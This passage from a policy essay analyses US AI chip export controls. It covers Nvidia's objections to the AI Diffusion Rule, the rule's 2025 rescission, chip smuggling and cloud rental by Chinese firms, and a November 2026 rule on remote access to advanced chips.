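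BIS never enforced the caps, so these results are better evidence about the loss of China than about the AI Diffusion Rule. They also depend on a boom that Nvidia is helping to finance. By July 2026 Nvidia had $99 billion of equity investments in other companies, and the next month it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for data centers that OpenAI will use. If American demand weakened, foreign buyers would matter far more. One of Nvidia's fastest-growing categories covers smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, and includes national AI projects of the kind Tier 2 governments wanted. The category's revenue rose 138 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 102 percent for the largest cloud companies, though Nvidia does not say how much of that revenue came from Tier 2.

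### Nvidia's lead and America's lead

Finkle treated Nvidia's sales and American leadership as nearly the same thing. They overlap, but a rule that reduced Nvidia's orders could still have increased the United States' share of the world's computing power if the chips went to American data centers instead.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, asked in the title of a January 2025 paper whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. His later commentary, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), explains why this was at least plausible. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but he thought the more important American advantage was total computing power, because the United States owned far more chips and better ones. He argued that this advantage could secure technological leadership if the country used it strategically. The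 AI Diffusion Rule was one attempt to do so, by attaching conditions to the chips other countries wanted. This approach works only while those countries cannot get the chips they need from another supplier. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that would have remained largely true through 2028.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, Egan (2025) argued that the country that deploys computing power around the world will have the most influence over the rules for its use. She warned that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other supply chains. China was putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund, and even close American partners had begun to call for computing power from outside the United States. She recommended keeping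 the most powerful systems in the United States and its closest allies while competing hard to supply other countries with somewhat less powerful ones.

Egan's position sounds like Nvidia's, and she welcomed the Trump administration's plan to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about ten times what Biden's default cap would have allowed the country over three years. But she wanted safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power, and stronger enforcement of the existing export controls. Under her strategy, the United States would have sold more chips abroad than under the AI Diffusion Rule, but the government would still have decided who could build the largest data centers, which is the kind of intervention Finkle objected to.

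## The security claim, the repeal and the controls that followed

Finkle said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security," and the only reason he gave was that it covered technology already on sale in gaming PCs. In his statement, he did not mention smuggling or renting chips, which advocates of export controls saw as the main ways Chinese companies got around the existing restrictions.

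A fairer reading of Nvidia's security claim is that the rule would have added too little to the 2022 and 2023 controls to justify its burdens. Read literally, the claim is false if the rule would have stopped even one smuggled shipment. Whether the fairer version holds depends on how much computing power was getting past the earlier controls and whether the rule would have reduced that amount.

### Smuggled chips

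The best-known estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China is in Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which CNAS published in June 2025. They put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has a count, and they had to work from indirect evidence such as press reports of smuggled shipments. Their median is nearly three times the number of H100s that an ordinary Tier 2 country could have imported under license in three years.

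In 2024 a seller could ship thousands of H100s to a Malaysian company without telling BIS, provided the company had no Chinese parent. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a smuggler could still have lied in license applications, notices and location reports, but investigators would have had records to check the lies against.

The small-order exception was the rule's weak point, because someone who controlled ten shell companies could have bought about 17,000 H100s a year without a license.

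Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wanted BIS to keep the rule and narrow that gap. In a position paper of 30 April 2025, two weeks before exporters had to comply, it recommended letting Tier 2 buyers get fewer chips without a license. It also recommended spending more on enforcement and letting Tier 2 countries with good security get more chips through agreements with Washington. Anthropic repeated accounts of smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics.

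Anthropic's example of chips smuggled with live lobsters was easy to mock. Racks of servers are hard to hide, but smugglers don't have to hide them if a company in a third country can order them openly and send them on. Both companies also had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad, while Anthropic bought computing power in bulk and competed with Chinese developers.

### Rented chips

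A Chinese company can rent time on an Nvidia chip over a network and train a model on it without owning the chip or bringing it into China. For years American export law allowed this. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese customer time on chips that would have needed a license to ship to that customer.

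The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this kind of remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* cites Megaspeed International, which filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

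The AI Diffusion Rule only partly restricted chip rental. It limited the training of the most advanced models for outsiders, but a Chinese customer could still have rented chips for smaller jobs. The rule's larger effect would have been indirect, by reducing the number of chips in Malaysia available to rent to anyone. A company building there on Megaspeed's scale would soon have reached the country cap and then needed validated status.

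Nvidia's claim that the rule would do "nothing" for US security is wrong, but a weaker version of it has some merit. The rule would have reduced remote access mainly by restricting everyone's supply, and capping Poland's chip imports was a very indirect way to limit a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

### The announcement of May 2025

The Commerce Department posted its announcement of the rule's rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. Some accounts date it a day earlier because the PDF version is dated 12 May, as GAO explained in its decision on non-enforcement. Commerce wrote on the web page that it "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it "initiated" one. The rule remained in the regulations, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, instructed his officials not to enforce it.

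The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the rescission by saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised to issue a replacement "in the future".

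Nvidia had made the first two complaints. The third came more from foreign governments, and Finkle's statement barely touched on it. BIS did not adopt Finkle's claim about security. In the same release, it announced guidance on protecting supply chains against diversion, warned of possible consequences for letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models, and alerted companies to the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, saw BIS siding with industry critics while taking "narrower aim" at China's access.

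Nvidia's influence on the decision is uncertain. The company opposed the rule publicly, and TechSpot reported that Jensen Huang had lobbied Trump to keep export controls loose. But much of the industry and some allied governments also opposed the rule, and Kessler presented the decision as a rejection of Biden's AI policies in general. The administration might therefore have dropped the rule even if Nvidia had said nothing. The overlap between Nvidia's reasoning and the administration's is consistent with Nvidia's influence, but the objections were obvious enough that both could have reached them independently.

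### Eighteen months without a replacement

Commerce did not send a draft of the promised replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations until late February 2026, and the entry later disappeared from the office's website without explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A US official told Reuters that the document had never been more than an early draft.

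The AI Diffusion Rule had also moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad from one section of the export regulations to another. BIS's decision to stop enforcing the rule therefore left companies asking whether the requirement still applied in its new section, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year later. The requirement had never lapsed, according to its guidance, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarized for exporters. By then some chips had probably gone. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, "very likely at scale", according to The Jakarta Post's *US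 to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). (Blackwell is the generation that includes the B200.)

The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reported that one chip-industry source put the number of chips exported that year in the hundreds of thousands. This is a single anonymous guess, not an estimate of smuggling, since the sellers may have believed they were acting legally. An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company, which could not ship such chips anyway.

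If the guess is even roughly right, a drafting accident may have let more chips reach Chinese companies than smugglers moved in 2024. This counts against the way Commerce withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, but it doesn't support the rule itself, because the requirement was older than the rule. Commerce could have removed the doubt with a short regulation in May 2025 restoring the old text.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

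### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The rule took effect on 19 November. It uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order had changed the government's terminology. The term does not refer to a more advanced kind of machine.

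The main new control covers data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS kept its position that renting is not an export, but made the shipment of the chips depend on who would use them. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or roughly 330 B200s.

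The control applies worldwide and also covers data centers that take on Chinese customers after their chips arrive. BIS reviews license applications case by case. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, saying they do not pose the same threat.

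BIS also began to require a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the parties meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. The rule also makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured without a license.

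BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted two provisions that remain, a license exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

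| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a license | Everywhere, with exceptions | Five added countries, those controlled before 2025, and data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies above the threshold |
| Country caps | About 50,000 H100s for most Tier 2 countries | None |
| Favored buyers | Companies from the United States and 18 partners | US companies, in the five added countries |
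| Renting to Chinese companies | Restricted mainly for training the most advanced models | License needed above about 760 H100s, except for recommender systems |
| Closed model weights | License needed above 10^26 operations | No control |
| Time before companies had to comply | 120 days for most requirements | None for new shipments; 90 days for existing services |

A Polish cloud company that wants 100,000 H100s no longer needs to become a validated end user, and if it has no Chinese customers it needs no license. But a Malaysian company now needs a license to buy 1,000 H100s, which it could have bought under the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception.

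### Nvidia's old objections and the new rule

The complaints about procedure apply at least as well to the November rule. The public again had no official draft to comment on, and this time most of the requirements took effect immediately, two months before comments were due. The rule is still long, at 132 pages according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), though it is shorter than the advance text Finkle complained about.

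The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the bureau's remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. TechSpot reported that McGuire called this "unprecedented" and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of standing in the way of action on chip exports for months.

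Finkle's charge of "rigging" markets also applies to the new controls. The AI Diffusion Rule favored companies from 18 partner countries as well as American ones, although American cloud companies were well placed to benefit. In the five named countries, the new exemption is for American companies only. A Japanese company building a data center in Malaysia needs a license, while an American competitor there only has to ensure that the reporting is done.

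The diplomatic harm that BIS complained of in 2025 now falls on fewer countries, but BIS has made a specific accusation against them. Singapore's government answered that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, told its data centers to comply with the US rules (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). The crackdown could "snuff out" the region's boom (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). If it does, Nvidia will lose sales there, and some of the Chinese tenants may turn to Huawei.

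The objection about scope is much weaker against the new rule. BIS dropped the country caps, and the rule will affect most buyers outside the named countries only if they rent to Chinese companies. Finkle had said the AI Diffusion Rule was only disguised as an "anti-China" measure, but that criticism doesn't apply to the new rule because it does target China.

His security claim does worst of all. An administration that shared his dislike of the AI Diffusion Rule spent eighteen months without it, then brought back licensing for the countries where diversion worried it most. It evidently thought that licensing does something for security. It also evidently thought that limiting Poland's chips does not, or at least not enough to be worth the trouble. (The timing, days after Huang's resignation, suggests that politics had a part in it too.)

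The new rule also has gaps. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that work as one, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips would be of little use for training one very large model, which needs closely linked chips, but they would be adequate for running finished models. A seller also has to know, or have reason to know, who the final customer is, and a reseller can hide that. The exemption for recommender systems may be the hardest part to police, since the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model.
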